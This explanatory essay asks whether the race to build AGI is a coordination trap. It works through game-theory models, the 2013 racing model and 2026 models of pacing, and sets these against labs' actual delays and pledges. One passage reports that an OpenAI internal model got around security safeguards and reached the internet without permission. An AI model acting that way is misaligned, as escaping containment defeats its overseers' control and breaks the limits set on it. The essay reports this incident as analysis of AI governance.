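# Is the AGI race a coordination trap no single lab can exit?

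## What would make the AGI race a trap?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build it, and those that train models at or near the highest level of capability so far are called frontier labs. In late 2026 the best-known American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Chinese companies are competing too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) mentions Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) backed by more than $53 billion. The American labs now say that AI development is moving too fast. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on one Saturday in September. In theory any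 of them could slow down at any time, as *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) points out. But they are under pressure not to, from competition, from a White House that fears losing its edge over China, and from the stock market listings that Anthropic and OpenAI have been preparing.

Slowing down can mean pacing, which is slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, or a pause, which stops the development of more capable models for a time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) represents both as a firm's choice of speed, from one (racing) down to zero (a pause). A firm at zero keeps the capability it has and can start again whenever it likes. Leaving the field is harder to undo, since a lab that has let its researchers go cannot easily resume development.

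### Three claims in one

"No single lab can exit the race" combines three claims. The first is that a lab that slowed down alone would lose too many customers, investors and staff, and too much say over how the technology turns out. The second is that the world would be no safer, because somebody else would build the same thing. The third is that the other labs would carry on exactly as before.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence. A company might make the world safer by stopping even if doing so ruined it, or it might stop with little harm to itself and change nothing. The danger claim also depends partly on the influence claim, since one lab's exit may matter little by itself but a great deal if two others follow.

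People who say that no lab can exit often make only one of the three claims. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies made only the cost claim when they wrote that each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. Fudenberg and Koh start from the influence claim, in which a firm fears that a rival will press ahead if the firm slows down. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject the influence claim, at least for states. They argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and that deterrence and offers of cooperation can make them less likely to.

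### Two games that are easy to confuse

A coordination trap is a situation in which every party would prefer that all slow down, but none finds it worthwhile to slow down alone. The standard test in game theory uses the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good. The race is a trap if everybody racing is an equilibrium and everybody would prefer that all hold back.

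The most famous game of this kind is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation first tried it in 1950, on two colleagues who played it a hundred times in a row. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the following numbers to show how advocates of racing see the contest for AGI. Only the ranking of the numbers matters.

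| Prisoner's dilemma | Lab B holds back | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| Lab A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by racing whether B holds back (4 against 3) or races (2 against 0). The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

Now change the order of the payoffs slightly. The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can bring down a deer only if all of them stay at their posts, while any one of them can run off and catch a hare alone. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, gives half a deer a value of 4, a hare 3, and waiting alone for a deer 0. With labs in place of hunters:

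| Stag hunt | Lab B holds back | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A holds back | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| Lab A races | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

Here A should hold back if B holds back, and race if B races. Everybody holding back and everybody racing are both equilibria, and which one the labs end up in depends on what each expects the other to do. Skyrms writes that rational players can reach the better one, but "they need a measure of trust to do so".

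The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt need different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust doesn't help, because a lab that is certain its rival will hold back has even more reason to race. Only changing the payoffs helps. If a government fined a lone racer 2 points, racing against a restrained rival would yield 2, less than the 3 from restraint, and the first table would become a stag hunt. If it fined every racer 3 points, holding back would be better whatever the rival did. In a stag hunt, the payoffs don't need to change. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that inspection works there by making a breach visible. Each side would still race if the other did, but neither has a reason to go first.

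How much a lab must trust its rival before holding back depends on the payoffs. With Skyrms's payoffs, a lab should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 75% likely to do the same. In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative version, each lab gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lab that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With those payoffs, a lab should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is above one in nine. Inspections can therefore be less reliable when a race would be worse for the labs and joint restraint better.

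Katzke and Futerman say the AGI race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, because a race to superintelligence risks great-power war, loss of control over the system, and a dangerous concentration of power at home. Roussel and colleagues say the type of game depends on how bad a loss of control would be. They compute one threshold of severity above which a state will pause if its rival pauses, and a higher one above which it will pause even if its rival races. The game is a stag hunt between the two thresholds. Below both, the states race, and the temptation is strongest when neither is clearly ahead.

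These authors all have states in mind, and their argument is weaker when applied to companies. Katzke and Futerman rely heavily on the danger of war, but a lab has no territory to defend, so that danger mostly falls on others. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) is about companies, and all three authors worked at OpenAI at the time. It lists five things that help rival developers cooperate on safety. Four are entries in the tables above: a large shared gain from cooperating, a small loss for a company that cooperates when others don't, a small gain for a company that cheats, and a large shared loss if everyone cheats. The fifth is trust. The paper also loosens the usual definition of a collective action problem, in which each party does better by defecting regardless of what others do. It requires only that each party does better by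 defecting given what it expects others to do. A stag hunt in which the players expect each other to defect therefore counts as a trap too.

### The 2013 model

The payoffs in the small tables are assumed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, derives its payoffs from a description of a race. Later work on AI races often refers back to it.

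In this model, n teams race to build the first AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely. Each chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability equal to the winning team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

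A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters relative to cutting corners. When µ is large, skimping on safety barely improves a team's chance of winning. When µ is close to zero, the winner depends almost entirely on who skimps most, and the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions.

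In the simplest version of the model, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Suppose all teams have chosen the same safety level s, and one of them considers lowering its own by a tiny amount ε.

The team gains because its chance of coming first rises by ε/µ. On average, a win is worth s to the team and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so winning instead of a rival is worth an extra se. The gain is therefore ε × se/µ.

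The loss comes from the races the team would have won anyway. It had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases its AI is now ε more likely to fail, so the loss is ε/n.

At an equilibrium the two balance, so se/µ = 1/n, which gives

s = µ/(en),

or s = 1 if the formula comes out above 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − s. More teams and more enmity both make the race more dangerous, and a larger µ makes it safer.

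### One case, worked through

Take two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1. The paper does not report the figures below, which are calculated from its model. The formula gives s = 0.5 for both teams, so the probability of disaster is 50%. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a team's expected payoff as s/n from its own wins plus (1 − e)s(n − 1)/n from its rivals' wins. With e = 1 the second term is zero, so each team expects 0.25.

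| Safety levels | Team A expects | Team B expects | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.5 (equilibrium) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| A 1, B 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.44 | 44% |
| Both 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% |
| A 0.82, B 1 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 12% |

In the second row, Team A exits alone by moving to full safety. This halves its payoff and lowers the danger by only six percentage points, because the careless team now wins seven races in eight. In this case, it is true that a lone exit hurts the team that leaves, and very nearly true that it doesn't reduce the danger.

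Both teams would be twice as well off at full safety, with no danger. But either team could then gain by cutting its safety level to about 0.82, which would let it win two races in three instead of one in two and raise its expected payoff from 0.5 to about 0.54. In what Armstrong and colleagues call a ratchet, the best answer to 0.82 is about 0.70, the best answer to 0.70 is about 0.62, and so on down to 0.5.

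Full safety fails here because a team can make a small cut, which gives up little safety and wins a close race. If the teams could choose only between safety levels of 0.5 and 1, they would be in a stag hunt, since a team that alone cut from 1 to 0.5 would get 0.44, less than the 0.5 it would get by staying at 1. Roussel and colleagues get their stag hunt partly by replacing the sliding scale with a choice between pausing and racing.

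The trap also depends heavily on the level of enmity, e. If e falls to 0.5 and nothing else changes, the formula gives s = 1, so both teams choose full safety on their own and there is no trap. With five teams and e back at 1, each team chooses s = 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Two of the paper's remedies follow from these results. One is to merge teams, since going from five to two would cut the chance of disaster from 80% to 50%. The other is to reduce enmity through shared technology, joint projects and common aims. A third remedy is an agreement to move away from the equilibrium together.

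### Knowing more can make it worse

People remember the paper for its result about information. In another two-team example, e = 1 but µ = 2, so skill counts for more. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, the formula gives full safety and the chance of disaster is zero.

If each team instead knows only its own capability x, then in the new equilibrium it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), which here is x/2. Weaker teams therefore take more risk. The stronger team still always wins, but when both teams are weak, the winner has taken a large risk. Averaged over all cases, the probability of disaster is 1/3.

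If everyone knows everything, the risk of disaster rises to 5/12. The leader's safety level then depends on ∆, its lead over the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the runner-up must lower its own safety level to s − ∆, which is also its expected payoff from winning. Its expected payoff from letting the leader win is s(1 − e). The two payoffs are equal at s = ∆/e, the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to challenge it. The leader is therefore safe when its margin is wide, but takes almost no precautions when the runner-up is close behind.

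Ignorance is always the safest condition in the model, but either private or public knowledge can be the most dangerous. With e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the probability of disaster is 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when all capabilities are public. Extra teams can also lower the risk instead of raising it. With private knowledge, e = 1 and µ = 10, the probability of disaster is 1.3% for two teams and 0.5% for five, since it is unlikely that all five are weak.

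In the LessWrong thread *ai arms race*, one reader objected that teams in the model set their safety level only once, while the leaders of a real lab might become much more careful on learning that their current work could be catastrophic. This objection weakens the finding that a team's knowledge of its own progress adds to the danger. It weakens the finding about rivals less, because a lab that sees a competitor close behind has a reason to hurry whenever it finds out.

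### What the model leaves out

Askell and colleagues warn that AI development may be a perpetual contest to stay ahead rather than a race that ends when somebody crosses a finish line. Repetition would change the incentives. In an example from Skyrms, two players in a prisoner's dilemma have a 60% chance of another round after each one, and each player either always defects or cooperates until the other defects. Two players who use the second strategy get 7.5 each over the whole game, while a defector who meets one of them gets 7, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. If another round is less than 50% likely, it stays a prisoner's dilemma. *To regulate or not* (2019), an early multi-round model of the AI race, has teams advance through a series of development steps. Careless teams move faster but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. That setback hits only the careless team,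 so the model is a poor guide to disasters that hit everyone.

Teams in the 2013 model also can't react to a rival, because they all choose at the same moment. The influence claim is therefore true by construction. Suppose instead that one of the two teams in the worked case could visibly bind itself to full safety. By the model's arithmetic, the other team's best response is then a safety level of 0.82, rather than the 0.5 it would otherwise have chosen (the last row of the table, with the names swapped). The danger falls from 50% to 12%, and the team that bound itself is better off, with an expected payoff of 0.33 instead of 0.25. With five teams, the team that leaves the race is much worse off, because it almost never wins. The other four settle at a safety level of about 0.25, and the danger falls only from 80% to 75%. So the answer depends on how many labs are close to the front and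 what they can see of one another, which is where the 2026 models become relevant.

Whether the race is a trap also depends on e, which is how much worse defeat is for a team than its own success, on a scale where disaster is worse by 1. At e = 1 a team minds a hated rival's success exactly as much as a disaster, which is a strange preference if the disaster is human extinction. At e = 0.5 disaster is twice as bad as defeat, and that was enough to remove the trap for two teams with µ = 1. With five teams, disaster would have to be five times as bad. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a catastrophe can be far worse than losing, and states start to pause when it is.

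This preference may be less strange for a company. Askell and colleagues observe that a firm can lose no more than it has, so it may give too little weight to the worst outcomes, and a firm bankrupted by a competitor also loses everything. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that if a catastrophe would hit all players equally, its size doesn't affect the decision to race, because the loss is the same whether a player moves first or lets its rival do so. The size does matter in the 2013 model, where a team that wins with better precautions lowers the odds of disaster. Whether fear of catastrophe can hold a lab back therefore depends on the danger claim, since a lab that believes the risk will be the same whoever wins has no reason to let that risk slow it down.

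## What happens if one lab slows down alone?

Unlike a team in the 2013 model, a real lab that slows down can watch how its rivals respond and speed up again if they don't slow down too. Fudenberg and Koh built their model around that possibility.

### Two firms that can change speed

Each of two firms can change its speed at any moment, and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which stands for progress in safety research and in the preparedness of institutions, rises at a constant rate g between the speeds of a pause (0) and a race (1). There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the risk grows as the firm gets further above it. A disaster permanently ends the profits of both firms.

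Until then, a firm's profit rises by α for each unit of capability it adds and falls by β for each unit its rival adds, with α larger than β. Pacing means moving at speed g, level with the threshold.

The risk of disaster grows during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh summarize it with one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster at which a race starting at the threshold would be worth as much to the firms as it is under the growing risk. The outcome depends on how the effective hazard compares with two cutoffs.

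| Effective hazard | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

Both cutoffs compare the hazard with growth in profits. If the two firms race instead of pacing, each adds capability faster by 1 − g. Each firm's extra progress raises its own profit growth by (1 − g)α and lowers its rival's by (1 − g)β. Racing together is therefore better for both only if the hazard is below the net gain, (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that paces while its rival races gives up the full (1 − g)α, since the rival's progress hurts it either way. It will pace alone, even briefly, only if the hazard exceeds that larger amount.

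The firms are trapped between the cutoffs, where both would prefer to pace together but neither will pace against a rival that always races. This makes the game a kind of stag hunt. The range is (1 − g)β wide, so it would disappear if a rival's progress didn't hurt a firm. Below the lower cutoff, the firms aren't trapped, because they would rather race. Other people might still want them to pace, since the model counts a disaster only as lost profit for the two firms.

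Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which falls between them, so racing and pacing are both equilibria. Two firms that start tied at the threshold would each get 0.40 from pacing together and 0.3448 from racing, measured per unit of their initial profit rate.

Now suppose one firm has a small lead and is exactly on the threshold. If it paces while its rival races, the rival soon catches up. If the rival then keeps racing, the former leader goes back to racing too, having given up its lead for a short period of safety. Its payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start.

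That is a loss of only 1.5%. If the rival instead begins to pace once it has caught up, the model's formulas give the leader about 0.370, 7% more than it gets by racing. With these numbers, the leader should slow down if it thinks its rival is at least 17% likely to follow.

A slowdown by the firm that is behind does not reduce the danger, because the risk depends only on the more capable firm. It also makes the leader less willing to wait, because its rival is now further away. If the race has already taken the leader far above the threshold, the leader races forever even if its rival is willing to pace, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and being exposed to disaster in the meantime.

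### Three labs that set their speed once

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, numerically models a race between three labs. Each lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Gan fixes the safety share at 5%, and each lab chooses a share for capability research that it keeps for the whole takeoff period. This period runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the stakes of all three.

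Two forces push the labs to go faster than they would jointly choose. First, they are competing for a commercial prize, and a one-year lead over two level rivals raises a lab's chance of winning it from one in three to 55%. Second, a lab that speeds up considers the risk to its own future profits but ignores the risk to its rivals' profits.

Gan compares the two forces by asking how much an extra month of delay must reduce the hazard, added up over the takeoff period, before a lab will accept it. For a racing lab, the answer is

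Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly the contest rewards an early arrival, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With Gan's numbers the total is about 8.3% a month. Ordinary discounting accounts for 0.25 points, the neglected risk to the other two labs for 0.5, and the contest for 7.5. If one common rule set the speed of all three labs, no lab could get ahead and the rule would count the whole risk, so only the 0.25 would remain.

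In the resulting race, the labs put 50% of their computing power into capability research and get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The common rule that is best for the labs jointly is close to a pause, allowing only 0.06% of computing power for capability research. Under this rule, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6%. A rule that could delay the end of the period by at most 12 months would leave the risk at 47%.

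The contest and labs' neglect of their rivals' losses each create far less risk alone than they do together. The risk would be 12% without the contest, and 33% with the contest if labs took full account of their rivals' losses.

These figures are based on assumptions about a scenario and are not estimates. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes the 50% research share and sets κ so that racing labs choose that share, so the contest's large effect is partly built into the model. In a version where the race carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap between racing and the common rule, down from 91%.

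Gan then holds one lab at a lower research share and lets the other two respond.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe if one lab holds back | Catastrophe if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

Gan concludes that restraint by one of three labs achieves much less than a common rule, between 27% and 30% of the reduction in risk. That would still cut the risk from 75% to 57%, a large gain in safety. These numbers contradict the claim that leaving the race would not lower the danger.

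Most of that fall comes from Gan's assumption that each lab is a separate source of risk. In the model, a lab that nearly stops removes almost a third of the hazard, which would lower the risk to about 61% even if its rivals didn't slow down at all. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the most capable firm creates risk, so a firm level with its rival wouldn't change the risk by stopping if the rival kept racing. Gan's assumption fits accidents that could happen at any lab, such as losing control of a model during training, while Fudenberg and Koh's fits dangers that appear when anyone first reaches a certain capability.

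A lab that slows down alone to a research share of 0.06% finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 1%. By Gan's payoff formula, its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, while each rival's more than doubles. The lab's loss is limited because it also benefits from the lower risk. Rivals don't always slow down in response. When the prize is small compared with what a lab keeps without winning, a little restraint by one lab makes the others speed up.

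### Why the models disagree about pledges

In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge by all three labs to adopt the common rule's speed would not hold. At that speed, an extra month of delay reduces the hazard by only 0.25%, while a racing lab needs a reduction of 8.3% to accept the delay. Each lab would therefore gain by speeding up again, and the others could not respond because every lab sets its speed only once.

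In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other's choices. Each can pace as long as the other does, and race forever once either firm stops pacing. The threat to race is credible as long as the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff, because racing is then the best response to a rival that races. Pacing can therefore last whenever both firms prefer it to a race. They don't need a regulator or a contract, but each must expect the other to follow this strategy.

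Labs must also be able to detect a breach. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between the moment a firm develops a capability and the moment its rival finds out. A firm that secretly races during the delay builds a lead that its rival can't undo. At intermediate levels of hazard, pacing can survive only up to a certain delay, beyond which each firm would rather cheat. If the hazard is high enough, pacing survives any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting an outside body such as METR, which evaluates frontier models, follow a lab's internal progress.

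This seems to contradict the 2013 model, in which knowing rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. In that model, a team can use the knowledge only to decide how much safety it must give up to win. When firms can react to each other, they can also use it to detect and punish a rival that breaks away. More openness about internal progress therefore helps if labs are ready to respond to what they see, but may do harm if they have already committed to a race.

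*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that the risk of a shared catastrophe deters nobody from racing. Suppose AGI costs I to deploy and is safe with probability p. If it is safe, the first player to deploy gets V and the other gets nothing. If it is not, both lose D. The first player expects pV − (1 − p)D − I, and the other expects −(1 − p)D. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same for both, so going first is better whenever pV exceeds I. With V = 100, p = 0.5, D = 200 and I = 10, deploying is worth −60 and letting the rival deploy is worth −100. Both players therefore rush to deploy even though they expect to lose, in what the paper calls the "suicide region". But the comparison assumes that if one player waits, the other deploys at once and with the same chance of disaster. It leaves out the possibility that both wait while safety research advances.

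### What happened when Anthropic slowed down

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, whatever its rivals did. The evaluators have since begun work, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November 30 essay by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026). The essay announced three further steps. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had halted the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It would also try waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for capability research.

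Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier Claude model and moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that push the frontier to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted in the LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The delay doesn't affect the models Anthropic already sells, so any loss of customers would come later.

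OpenAI had also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Both companies acknowledge that slowing down hurts their competitive position, but both did it without waiting for a common rule. So a leading lab can withstand a delay of some weeks, but these two delays don't show whether it could withstand a year. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought the two delays were about equally long, in which case neither lab may have lost much ground to the other.

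Anthropic's delay probably did little to slow the arrival of dangerous AI. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project estimates it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. The group used its own forecasting model and assumed that Anthropic held back one pretraining run while continuing the rest of its research and development. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

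The 14-day wait could achieve more, because it would apply to each new frontier model and those models help build their successors. If Anthropic kept it up throughout takeoff, the group's model projects that AI would fully automate AI research a median of about two weeks later than it otherwise would, and become able to do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. But Anthropic has so far adopted the wait only as an experiment.

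Days of delay are an incomplete measure of safety. Anthropic said it wanted the six weeks mainly to protect its model weights (the files that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve the model's alignment. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the gap between capability and a safety threshold. Moving 100 people to safety work might raise that threshold even if the frontier hardly slows, but the threshold in their model rises at a fixed rate, so it can't be used to estimate how much the move would help. Gan's model does vary safety effort, though only for all labs at once. In it, raising the safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power cuts the risk from 75% to 54%, even though the labs respond by putting more into capability research.

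Amodei argues that a lab can also move its rivals by example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have told them. He is describing his own company's strategy, but the outside evaluators support his argument. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that OpenAI promised to match them and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, backed independent auditors and shared safety standards.

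The more demanding steps have had less effect. On the day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Lotz reports that it also proposed shared safety standards. Both would apply to the whole industry. No rival is known to have matched Anthropic's training delay, its halt on releases or its 14-day wait, though by early December rivals had had only a few days to do so.

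A lab's example can also push its rivals to race. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic induces others to race toward superintelligence while also inducing them to improve their safety practices. Amodei acknowledges this tension. He says that a lab has more influence when it leads, but that leading also speeds up the field. He adds that a lab has some influence even from behind, which Mowshowitz sees as a reason for Anthropic not to insist on being first.

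A rival deciding whether to follow would also need to know that the slowdown was real. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. A reply suggested that an insider would blow the whistle on a fake delay. Evaluators with an employee's access could check directly and, if their terms allowed it, tell rivals what they found. That would shorten the detection delay that makes pacing fragile in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Bringing in evaluators, the one step OpenAI promised to match, may therefore affect the other labs' choices more than the six-week slowdown did.

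## Is "someone else will build it" a good reason to keep going?

The labs that slowed down in 2026 went on building, and their leaders' usual reason is that somebody else would otherwise build the same thing. Elon Musk gave a version of this reason when he launched xAI in July 2023, after signing an open letter that March asking for a six-month pause. He said he would pause superintelligence if he could, but that a pause didn't seem realistic. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that refusing to build AI deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

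### What the leaders have said

Many of the labs' statements are wishes. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that "it would be good for the world to have the option" to slow or pause AI development, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules. Amodei and several of his co-founders then signed *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories want to be able to slow down, but as The Decoder pointed out, they didn't call for a pause.

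Some lab leaders have also expressed willingness to slow down if others do. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would back a pause if every other company and country joined in, and he said he thought so. Of the three steps in Amodei's September essay, Anthropic took only the first, admitting outside evaluators, by itself. The other two, common limits among companies in democracies and coordination with authoritarian governments, depend on others.

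Sam Altman's position has changed the most. When the podcaster Theo Von asked him in July 2025 whether AI should slow down, he described a race whose values would echo for generations, Fortune (2025) reported. In August 2026 he told TIME that it was "a good time to slow down", according to Techmeme's summary, and that safety mattered more than "any company's momentum", as quoted in ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026). In September he told his staff that OpenAI might slow down, perhaps together with other labs, some of which might not agree, according to a Bloomberg account relayed by Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site. Days later he acknowledged that pacing would have downsides, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). He added that OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible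 safety case, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). That condition would apply whatever rivals did, but OpenAI would decide what counts as credible.

In November Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. This promise also doesn't depend on what rivals do, but he gave no test for when it would apply.

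### Commitments with a trigger

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Under this clause, the prospect of someone else building AGI carefully is a reason to stop rather than to keep going. OpenAI judges for itself whether a rival qualifies, and it has apparently never invoked the clause.

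OpenAI has acted on a different trigger. Its Preparedness Framework, an internal safety policy, committed it to pause development of a model that reached a "Critical" level of risk. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI judged that Astra, then unreleased, had reached that level in cybersecurity. It slowed work on Astra and later paused some other training. Days before OpenAI announced the wider pause, Anthropic had insisted that it did not need to slow down because its own safety measures were good enough, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI therefore held back under a written commitment before its closest rival had agreed to anything.

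Since April 2025 the framework has also allowed OpenAI to "adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reports that this provision drew criticism. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other labs adopted similar ones.

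Anthropic has gone further in making its promises depend on rivals. Until February 2026, its policy was to hold back any model that lacked adequate safeguards, whatever other labs did, though it could always revise the policy. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes three situations in which its obligations depend on what rivals do.

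| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
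| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" means roughly that the model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that automated research has doubled the pace of AI progress.

At least one lab, Anthropic, has published a pledge that names its conditions, but the pledge to delay doesn't cover the race at its worst. If several labs are close together and one of them is careless, neither of the first two rows of the table applies. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause in cases outside the table. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

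### The argument in four steps

Anthropic gave a reason for the change. If one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong protections, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. If our lab stops, others will build the same AI.
2. They will build it at about the same time.
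3. They will be no more careful than we would have been.
4. So our taking part does no harm, and may do some good.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that our taking part doesn't make the others faster or less careful. Critics object mostly to this assumption.

### Would others build it anyway?

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), the AI researcher Katja Grace lists technologies that people held back despite their value. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about half a million people a year. Biologists agreed to halt some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s. Scientists have also held back from cloning humans.

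These cases show that a valuable technology doesn't always get built. They are weaker evidence about AI because so much money is going into it. OpenAI alone expects to spend $50 billion on computing power this year, according to ThePrint. The restraint in Grace's examples also came largely from a regulator or a whole profession, so the examples support a rule for all labs more than one lab's decision to leave the race alone.

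In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh questions the claim that China would build AGI first if America held back. He argues that there is little evidence of a Chinese state race to AGI, and that talk of such a race could help start one. Alibaba's roadmap to superintelligence is evidence against his view as it applies to companies, but it is weaker evidence of what Beijing intends. His point about talk also applies to the labs, since each cites its rivals' spending and releases as proof that the race will go on, and its rivals cite its own in the same way.

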